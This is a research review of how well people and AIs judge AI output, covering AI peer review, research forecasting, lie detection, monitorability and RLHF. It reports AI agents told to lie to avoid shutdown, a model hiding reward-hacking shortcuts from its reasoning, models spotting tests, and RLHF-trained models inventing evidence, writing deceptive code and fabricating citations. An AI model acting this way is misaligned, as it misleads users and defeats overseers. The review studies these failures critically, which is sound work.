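In a trial for the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that producing the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system could run code and search the web. It assessed different aspects of each paper in separate stages, then criticised and revised its draft. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations.

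The conference collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated human or AI reviews on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 47% of committee members said the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

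The survey was voluntary and collected opinions, and nobody checked whether the errors the AI reported were real. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the AI couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

Biswas and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on papers from the previous year's conference. An AI model planted a weakness in each of 783 copies of these papers, and another model judged whether the resulting review identified it. The researchers compared the full system with a single request to review the paper.

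| Where the planted weakness was | Altered papers | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the paper's overall argument) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Working in stages clearly helped, but the system left some of the weaknesses it found out of the finished reviews. The stage devoted to significance identified 53% of the weaknesses in that area, and the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

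The 64% isn't comparable to the 29% that *BMJ* reviewers found in 2008. Those reviewers read medical trials with 14 errors each, planted by people. The AI system read computer science papers with one error each, planted by another AI, which may have made the errors easier for it to spot. A fair comparison would give the same altered papers to human reviewers, which Biswas and colleagues didn't do. It would also count false alarms.

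### Predicting which research idea will work

Reviewers of a finished paper can look at its results, but funders and research managers often have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. This is becoming more common because AI systems can produce hundreds of ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how well specialists judge untested ideas.

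Each item in their test describes a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and two methods for reaching it. The rater predicts which method did better, and the correct answer is the one that won on more of the benchmarks used to measure success in a published paper. The researchers extracted 1,585 such pairs for testing and another 6,000 for training. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

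The AI system combined a version of GPT-4.1, which the researchers had trained on the 6,000 pairs, with a tool that searched for and summarised related papers. At least one idea in every test pair was published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the search tool couldn't retrieve anything published after that month.

The human raters were 25 specialists in language technology. They had written an average of 19 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The researchers excluded the three answers from people who had already read about both ideas.

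| Who predicted | Right (of 45 pairs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The 60% isn't evidence that some specialists were good at the task, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using the same pairs they then scored. There were about nine pairs per topic. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

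The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 63%, so the specialists may be somewhat better than chance. The AI system's lead of seven pairs isn't conclusive either. It would be statistically significant only if the specialists were right on at most one pair that the system got wrong, and the paper doesn't report how the right answers overlapped. The system's score of 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it can predict outcomes.

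Wen and colleagues also report that untrained AI models did no better than guessing, with GPT-4.1 scoring 52% even with the search tool, but their scoring method may have hidden some ability to predict outcomes. They asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and marked it wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25% under this rule, while one that changed its answer on a quarter of the pairs and was right on 69% of the rest would score 52%. The trained system was scored the same way, so its score is, if anything, too low.

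### Weak judgement or unpredictable results?

When specialists score 49%, they may be judging badly, or nobody may be able to predict the outcome. The trained system's results show that the outcomes are not wholly unpredictable. Even if it got every predictable pair right, its 77% score means that at most 46% of the pairs were pure coin flips. The specialists' pairs may have been harder than most, since Wen and colleagues describe them as a challenging subset and the system also scored lower on them.

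The specialists also seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what works. They agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Guessing is a better comparison for this figure than agreement between conference reviewers, which Wen and colleagues use. Because each person's vote counts towards the majority, five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The difference is too large to be luck, so something in the descriptions led the specialists to the same answers without helping them pick the winner. It may have been mathematical complexity, because specialists were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

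Practice may account for much of the system's advantage. It was trained on 6,000 pairs with known results, and GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without that training. The specialists had no comparable practice, because researchers see how their own projects turn out slowly and in small numbers. Practicing on a few hundred past pairs with feedback might improve their predictions too, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

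Another possibility is that the system learned to recognise winners without judging the ideas. Authors usually publish a new method because it beats older ones, so a model could do well by identifying the authors' own method. The researchers checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it favour them either. It also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tested, although a set that small gives only a rough figure. Even so, the answers counted as correct rest on one team's reported results, and nobody checked whether another team could reproduce them.

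In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, correctly predicted 77.1% of outcomes, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A version that also explained its predictions scored 71.4%.

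This is weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' result. Mule and colleagues made sure no idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets cover the same years, and the rankings were public. A model's original training data may therefore have included how some of the methods turned out. To guard against this, the researchers also collected 705 pairs from papers in other fields from 2024 onwards, and report that the model's skill carried over to these and to the pairs from the earlier study. They used no human raters, so the study doesn't show how specialists would have done on its pairs.

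Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested broader predictions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They used 4,760 real advances in eight fields to write questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date and, separately, which of four approaches would make it possible. Six AI models scored between 45% and 53% on whether an advance would happen, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 79% on which approach would work, compared with 25% for guessing.

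GPT-5.4 was right about whether something would happen 50% of the time for events before the end of its training data and 49% of the time for events after it. An unpredictable future can't explain the errors about past events, so these results don't show that the methods of science are predictable and its successes are not. The questions may be the problem, since many of them take a very specific finding and change a detail. One question was whether a particular type of drug would strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine in mice without further slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a narrow result was unlikely to appear by the deadline, but a team published it that month.

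## Detecting subtle deception

Most of the wrong answers in the experiments so far were honest mistakes or errors that researchers had planted. Deception is different because whoever produced the statement wants the rater to believe it. Psychologists have tested since at least 1941 how well people detect each other's lies, and on average people do only slightly better than guessing. Visitors to a science festival who questioned lying AIs did about as well.

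### What counts as deception

Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. An AI that gives the wrong date for a treaty may be repeating an error from its training data, or it may have the right date and give a wrong one to mislead. Only the second is deception, but the sentence may be identical in both cases. A rater with a reference book can show that the date is wrong, but can't tell from the sentence alone whether the AI was deceiving.

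An omission is deceptive only if the speaker intends it to create a false belief. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reviews several theories, one of which predicts that omission is the most common way to deceive. Deceptive omissions may be especially hard for raters to detect because there is no false sentence to check.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites a working definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for purposes other than the truth. This definition avoids much of the dispute over whether an AI can intend anything. In practice, experimenters usually tell a person or an AI to lie and use that instruction as the gold label.

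Tests of whether people can recognise AI-made text, voices or pictures don't measure how well they detect lies. Someone could identify every AI-written email in a pile and still believe a false claim in each one, or mistake a synthetic voice for a person's and still notice a lie.

### How well people detect each other's lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 recorded statements by strangers. A statement typically lasted just under a minute. The judges had no training or equipment, and seldom any reward for being right.

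People asked to tell lies from truths were right 54% of the time on average. More than three quarters of the 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts scored above 50%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The weighted average is 53.5%, with a 95% interval of 53.3% to 53.6%. With this many judgements, luck can't explain the result, but the advantage over guessing is tiny.

Bond and DePaulo could separate the results for truths and lies in 207 groups. On average, people in these groups correctly judged 61% of truths and 48% of lies. These averages give a d′ of about 0.23, far below the figure of about 1.3 for the clinicians who judged GPT-4's medical answers.

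Bond and DePaulo see the 54% more favorably. They calculate that people's ability to distinguish lies from truths, measured against the spread in judges' scores, is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This supports the idea that the ability exists, but it doesn't make a single verdict more reliable, and the effect looks large partly because judges differ so little from one another.

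Choosing different raters doesn't seem to help much. Police officers, judges and psychologists are no more accurate at detecting deception than students, and confident people are no more accurate than unsure ones.

### Truth bias

People in these experiments called 57% of statements true, though exactly half were true in 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. It raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies, so a person's overall score depends on how many of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the implications of using equal numbers of truths and lies.

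Suppose three raters each judge 100 statements, and their judging habits don't change with the number of lies. The first performs like the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data. The second can't tell lies from truths at all and says "true" 80% of the time. The third says "true" every time.

| Rater | Lies caught | Truths accepted | Accuracy with 10 lies | Accuracy with 50 lies | Accuracy with 90 lies |
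|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 48% | 61% | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| Says "true" 80% of the time, at random | 20% | 80% | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Always says "true" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Of those compared, only the average person can detect lies at all, yet that person scores lowest when lies are rare. With 10 lies in 100 statements, the average person would accuse about 40 speakers, of whom only about 5 would be lying. A rater this weak would likewise produce mostly false alarms when checking an AI that is usually honest.

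Groups of judges differ much more in how suspicious they are (the criterion c in signal detection theory) than in how well they tell lies from truths (d′). Across Bond and DePaulo's studies, d′ stayed low, and the share of statements that people called true was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (r = −0.008). Groups that caught more of the lies also tended to reject more of the truths.

### Wrong signs, faint signs or missing evidence

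*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested two explanations for these results. People may rely on the wrong signs of lying, or there may be few reliable signs.

People hold doubtful beliefs about the signs of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which could count against an honest person with a lot at stake. But correcting these beliefs would help only if better signs existed, and Markowitz and Levine cite a 2003 review suggesting that most signs are faint and unreliable.

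Communication researcher Timothy Levine has a different account, truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and that listeners passively believe what they hear. If most statements are true, believing them is usually right, as the bottom row of the table shows. On this view, truth bias is a sensible habit that looks like a defect in experiments where half the statements are lies.

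Markowitz and Levine also object that the usual experiment allows neither evidence nor confessions, which they consider the two best ways to detect lies. A judge who watches a stranger deny cheating for 52 seconds can't ask a witness or look at the exam paper. In response to the 54% figure, researchers who take this view point to studies in which judges had usable evidence and were more accurate.

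That reply is plausible, and it fits the results of Irons and colleagues, whose lay raters caught most of the false AI answers when they could compare the answers with the source article. The 54% is best read as a measure of how well people judge a stranger's manner and words, and it may be a poor guide to how well they would do in an investigation.

AI judges don't seem to do much better than people do from the words alone. Markowitz and Levine had four models judge whether 700 statements by people were honest, including court testimony, hotel reviews and denials of cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time without help and 54.5% of the time when they could look up passages from research on one of seven theories of deception.

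As with the human groups, the choice of theory greatly changed how suspicious the models were but hardly changed their accuracy. They called 88% of statements true when given material on truth-default theory, but only 32% when given material on the verifiability approach, which treats checkable details as a sign of honesty. The four models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the best of 2026, so stronger models might do better. The type of statement also seems to matter. In earlier work that Markowitz and Levine cite, AI accuracy was nearly 80% on real trial testimony but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews.

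### Questioning two AIs when one may be lying

Candussio and colleagues used a detective game at an Italian science festival to test how well people detect lies by AI. The player questions two GPT-4.1 agents about an incident such as the misuse of an email account. One agent has instructions to answer truthfully, while the other is the culprit in the story and may lie about it. Each tries to persuade the player to keep it switched on.

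The player knows from the start that both agents are AIs and that exactly one is deceptive. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, in any order, and neither agent sees the other's conversation. The player then shuts off the agent that seems to be lying.

Over three days, players completed 415 sessions and picked the deceptive agent in 235 of them (56.6%). The 95% interval is about 52% to 61%, so players probably did slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

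Truth bias can't explain the low score, because players had to accuse one of the two agents. The standard formula for a choice between two options, d′ = √2 · z(accuracy), gives about 0.24, almost the same as the 0.23 from Bond and DePaulo's averages for human lies. The match is partly luck, since the interval for the game runs from about 0.07 to 0.41 and the two tasks have little in common.

None of the players' usual tactics clearly helped:

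- In 65% of sessions, players asked both agents nearly the same questions. Correct and incorrect sessions hardly differed in how much the questions overlapped.
- Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, about the same as everyone else.
- Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, against 59.5% for those who didn't.
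- Players who directly accused an agent were right 50.6% of the time, against 60.2% for those who didn't.

The last two differences could be due to chance, though the one for accusations is close to statistically significant. Candussio and colleagues suggest that asking about facts failed because both agents knew the shared facts equally well. Players also couldn't check what they heard. An access log is good evidence for someone who can open it, but players could only ask an agent what it contained.

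Accuracy also varied with the story, from 59.9% for the email case to 46.7% for one in which the culprit impersonates a superhero. The researchers suspect that a false identity is harder to detect than a false alibi, but the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant either.

### Cues that the players didn't use

The deceptive agent wrote slightly less than the truthful one, hedged more (with words such as "perhaps" and "probably"), and more often answered the player with a question.

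| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on these features and the use of ellipses. It picked the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than the players did. Even the rule "choose the agent that wrote less" was right 60.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that players missed the most useful cues because they focused on what the agents claimed rather than how they said it.

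The 19-point gap probably overstates how badly people judged. The statistical model was trained on hundreds of sessions with the right answers, while a first-time player had seen no examples. Wen and colleagues' trained forecaster had the same advantage over the human forecasters. People might do much better if told to watch for evasive questions, but the festival players received no such advice. A difference of four words per answer, however, is far too small for anyone to notice while playing.

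The cues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 with these instructions. A different model might lie without hedging, and a rater who had learned to associate hedging with lies would then accuse honest systems that admit uncertainty.

A public game has other limits as a measure of accuracy. Nobody recorded the players' ages or their experience with chatbots, and everyone played in Italian. People could replay a story with the roles reassigned after learning who had lied the first time, so the 415 sessions are not fully independent and the true interval is somewhat wider than 52% to 61%. The deceptive agent was also free to tell the truth, so some sessions may have contained few lies or none.

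The game was easier than real life in one respect, because players knew that one of the two agents was deceptive. A person using a single AI assistant has no such warning. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard the people they talk to as honest, and if this carries over to AI, many users would never look for a lie. Reading a transcript afterwards isn't reliably better, since the lay raters in Xu and colleagues' study scored from chance to 78% on three sets of possibly deceptive conversations.

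### What raters can see of an AI's reasoning

A rater judging a chatbot usually has no face to watch, but this may matter little because people learn little from faces. The system's actions and the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act are better evidence, which is why Xu and colleagues hid that reasoning from their raters.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Findings from Google and AISI in late 2026 suggest this has begun. These findings concern the evidence available to raters, and neither organisation measured how accurately human raters use it.

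Google's example is a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

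During the run, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A rater who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem was shrinking.

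In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run shows that the model's reasoning left out important shortcuts, but the figures don't establish that the model was trying to mislead anyone. The reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, when it mentioned nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts.

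### When a model suspects a test

AISI tests new models before their release. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

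A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two. The company used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test was connected to a particular choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

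Even a rater who catches every lie could underestimate a model's dishonesty if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose, as an invented worst case, that a model deceives people in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it identifies a task as a possible test, which it does in 96% of test runs. Deception would then appear in 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%, of the test transcripts. The rater would find about 2 lies in 1,000 test transcripts, while 1,000 ordinary tasks would contain about 50, so the rater would underestimate the rate of deception in ordinary tasks by a factor of 25.

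## Whether training on human approval makes raters worse

The experiments so far measured how well people judge existing AI output. But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's verdicts, which changes the output that later raters judge. It could teach a model to make the mistakes that raters overlook. The main experiment with human raters seems to confirm this, but later researchers found serious problems in how its models were trained.

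### The argument and what each step needs

1. Raters approve some wrong outputs.
2. Training rewards the outputs that raters approve, whether or not they are right.
3. The trained model therefore makes more of the errors that raters miss.
4. People who judge the trained model are therefore right less often.

Many experiments show that raters approve some wrong outputs, but the argument holds only if raters also miss some kinds of error more than others. If they approved 40% of all wrong outputs regardless of content, every kind of wrong output would earn the same average reward, and training would not favor one kind over another.

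The second step requires the reward model to share the raters' blind spots. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers publish little about their ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how often raters agreed in their methods sections.

The third step is the most disputable because right answers also earn approval. A model may get the most approval by giving the right answer if it can find it. Otherwise, it can gain approval only by making wrong answers more convincing. An experiment therefore has to track how often the model is right as well as how often people approve.

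The fourth step doesn't automatically follow from the third. Suppose a model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong, half of them obviously and half subtly. Raters approve 10% of the obvious errors, 70% of the subtle ones and 90% of the right answers. They therefore approve 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a wrong approval rate of 40%, and 78% of their verdicts are right. If training corrects every obvious error and changes nothing else, the wrong approval rate rises to 70%, but raters now approve 14 wrong answers instead of 16, and their accuracy is still 78%. The wrong approval rate can thus rise because the model improved, unless the experimenter compares wrong answers to the same questions.

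### Testing raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) made that comparison on reading questions and on programs.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, with the options cut to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose one and argued for it. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a solution to an APPS problem was correct, and they could write tests and run the code. These were fairly good raters, since the researchers had dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a trial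 round, including people who agreed blindly with the model.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and neither learned from these raters' verdicts. The researchers used three substitutes for human approval:

- The task-specific reward for reading came from a model that imitated earlier raters' verdicts on similar answers.
- The general reward for reading came from a model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AIs.
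- The reward for programs was a simple rule. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The rule for programs imitated the raters well. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the raters' own verdicts.

For 250 questions per dataset, raters judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. No one judged the same question twice. The researchers calculated the wrong-approval rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the composition effect in the example above can't explain a rise.

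| Task and reward | Rater error | Accuracy | Wrong approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before the model was trained, raters' accuracy on the reading questions was somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing. It was about 50% after training with the general reward and below 50% after training with the task-specific reward. Treating the 250 verdicts as a simple random sample gives an interval of about 35% to 48% for this last result. The true interval is wider because the researchers oversampled some questions and then reweighted the results.

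Most of the programs were wrong, so the baseline for the students' accuracy should be a rater who rejected every program rather than a coin flip. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tested the released version of the initial model and found that it solved 35% of the problems, similar to the original figure, so that rater would have scored about 65%. The students scored only about four points above this baseline before the model was trained on human approval and, assuming the share of correct programs hardly changed, about 11 points below it afterwards. They could still tell correct programs from wrong ones to some degree. If the wrong approval rates in the table hold for all the wrong programs, their balanced accuracy was roughly 68% before training and 55% after.

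Most of the additional mistakes were wrong approvals. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell by 1.8. Given the 7.4-point rise in error, wrong approvals must have grown by 9.3 points as a share of all outputs, while wrong rejections shrank by 1.9. The result for the task-specific reward is harder to explain, because approval rose by only 6.0 points while error rose by 15.6. Unless correctness changed a lot, raters must also have rejected more right answers.

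Error rose for most raters, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. It rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. All three average increases were statistically significant, though the one for programs only barely (p = 0.049). Raters also didn't try less hard on the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

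### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. It would argue for one option and then switch to the other, or invent evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, it argued for one option throughout and invented evidence that supported it. In one case it made up statistics on the economics of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

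The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its rater tried.

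Some of the rise in the wrong approval rate may come from better writing. People can easily reject a self-contradictory argument, so any training that made the model more coherent could raise the rate. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the wrong approval rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. This is good evidence that the imitation rewards, rather than training in general, caused the rise.

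The same control also showed that a developer who relied on human approval would have missed a real improvement. The reading model was right more often, but its arguments were unconvincing, many raters said they were unsure, and approval hardly rose.

An automatic detector didn't solve the problem either. The method, which reads a model's internal activity, works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but an adapted version did little better than chance on the model trained on human approval.

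### Missing stories

Chandna and colleagues had meant to build on this work. They reran the training for reading questions with the general reward and got the same pattern, with the reward rising and correctness falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This led them to look closely at the code, where they found two major problems:

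- The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- The reward model never saw the story. It received the question, the two options and the argument, so it could judge how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it.

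Both problems affect the third step of the argument, because if the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except how persuasive the model's answers are.

The critics then gave the full story to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

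The critics had made these changes together, so they ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the same text missing as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story mattered a great deal. They also saw no reward hacking in this version, but they defined it as reward rising while correctness falls. A model that became more persuasive while staying 50% correct wouldn't meet that definition, and it could still fool more raters.

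The control run by Wen and colleagues also complicates the critique, because correctness rose when they rewarded it directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have been able to learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the options.

The evidence on programs is less clear. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused raters. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

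### The reply, and what is left of the result

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that a flawed reward model was part of the design, because limited information and shortened texts are realistic features of human evaluation. Their first author added that human judges in an earlier experiment had also seen only part of the story.

The reply is partly convincing. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so hurried raters do judge partly by how an argument sounds. But the raters in this study had the passage in front of them and could look for a quotation, and the judges in the earlier experiment had other information they could use. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify shortening the story for the model being trained. The paper presented its training as standard practice. An appendix table shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the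 story, but the paper never discusses this.

The critics didn't repeat the human study, and nothing they found casts doubt on the raters' scores. People were worse at judging these trained models' outputs, and on reading questions their accuracy fell to chance or below. But the critics' findings do cast doubt on the claim that ordinary training has this effect, at least for reading questions.

It is also unclear how well raters would judge the corrected model. Suppose they approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, as they did for the original model after training with the general reward. Only 28% of its answers are wrong, so raters would wrongly approve about 20% of all its answers. In the original experiment, they wrongly approved about 22% before training and 35% after. Even under this pessimistic assumption, raters would miss slightly fewer mistakes than they did before any training. Finding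 out would require repeating the human study with the corrected models, again comparing questions that both versions get wrong.

### Newer evidence from chatbots and citations

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot had access to every feature of the options, but the customer had to ask about them. They scored each outcome as 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable product, between 0 and 1 if they bought a more expensive suitable one, 0 if they bought nothing, and −1 if they bought an unsuitable one.

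When training rewarded immediate satisfaction, ratings rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution when neither did. A second set of chatbots learned from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase, and both satisfaction and outcomes improved. In an online study with human participants, this second set also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

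This experiment avoids one problem with the reading study, because the chatbot had the facts it needed to answer truthfully. Training still moved it towards false claims, probably because "none of these has 8K" is a disappointing answer and the customer couldn't check it. However, the ratings used in training came from another AI model standing in for customers. The human study measured choices and satisfaction, not how often people correctly judged a claim, so it supports the third step of the argument but doesn't test the fourth.

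Models that companies have released show a similar pattern with citations, which people seldom check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open-weight models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before this training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but generally not in the raw ones. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

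A rater who counted references without opening them would have the same preference. But the study had no human raters, and it wrongly predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, since a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations on request, whether or not it knew any. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

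## Written critiques as help

If training on human approval favours errors that raters overlook, one remedy is to have a second model point them out. A critique is a written list of claimed errors in an answer, which the rater checks before giving a verdict. Critiques have helped people list more flaws in summaries, but in a controlled experiment, an AI review didn't increase the number of serious flaws that professional developers found.

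### How a critique model works

The model reads a question and an answer and writes comments, usually attaching each one to a passage in the answer. The rater keeps the comments they judge valid, deletes the rest and adds comments on any errors the model missed.

Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate critiques written by people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe a longer process, which produced OpenAI's CriticGPT:

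1. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered program.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
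4. For each new program, CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques. The system chose the one with the highest total of its reward score and a bonus for each passage it commented on.

Inserting a bug gave the contractors something definite to look for when they ranked critiques. On unaltered programs they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. A larger bonus in the last step gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

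### Is checking an error easier than finding one?

In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but the contractor changed it to use `[[]] * n`, which repeats the same list n times. A reader who has seen a comment about this line only has to change one list and see whether the others change too, instead of having to suspect every line of the program.

The advantage is less clear when an error takes judgement to confirm. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, people were right 66% of the time alone, 83% after seeing two other people's answers, and 91% after also seeing two critiques of those answers. But people who saw critiques also benefited from more people's work, so the researchers compared them with majority votes among people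 who had seen only the answers, keeping total work about equal. In this comparison, critiques added an average of only 1.6 percentage points across five subjects.

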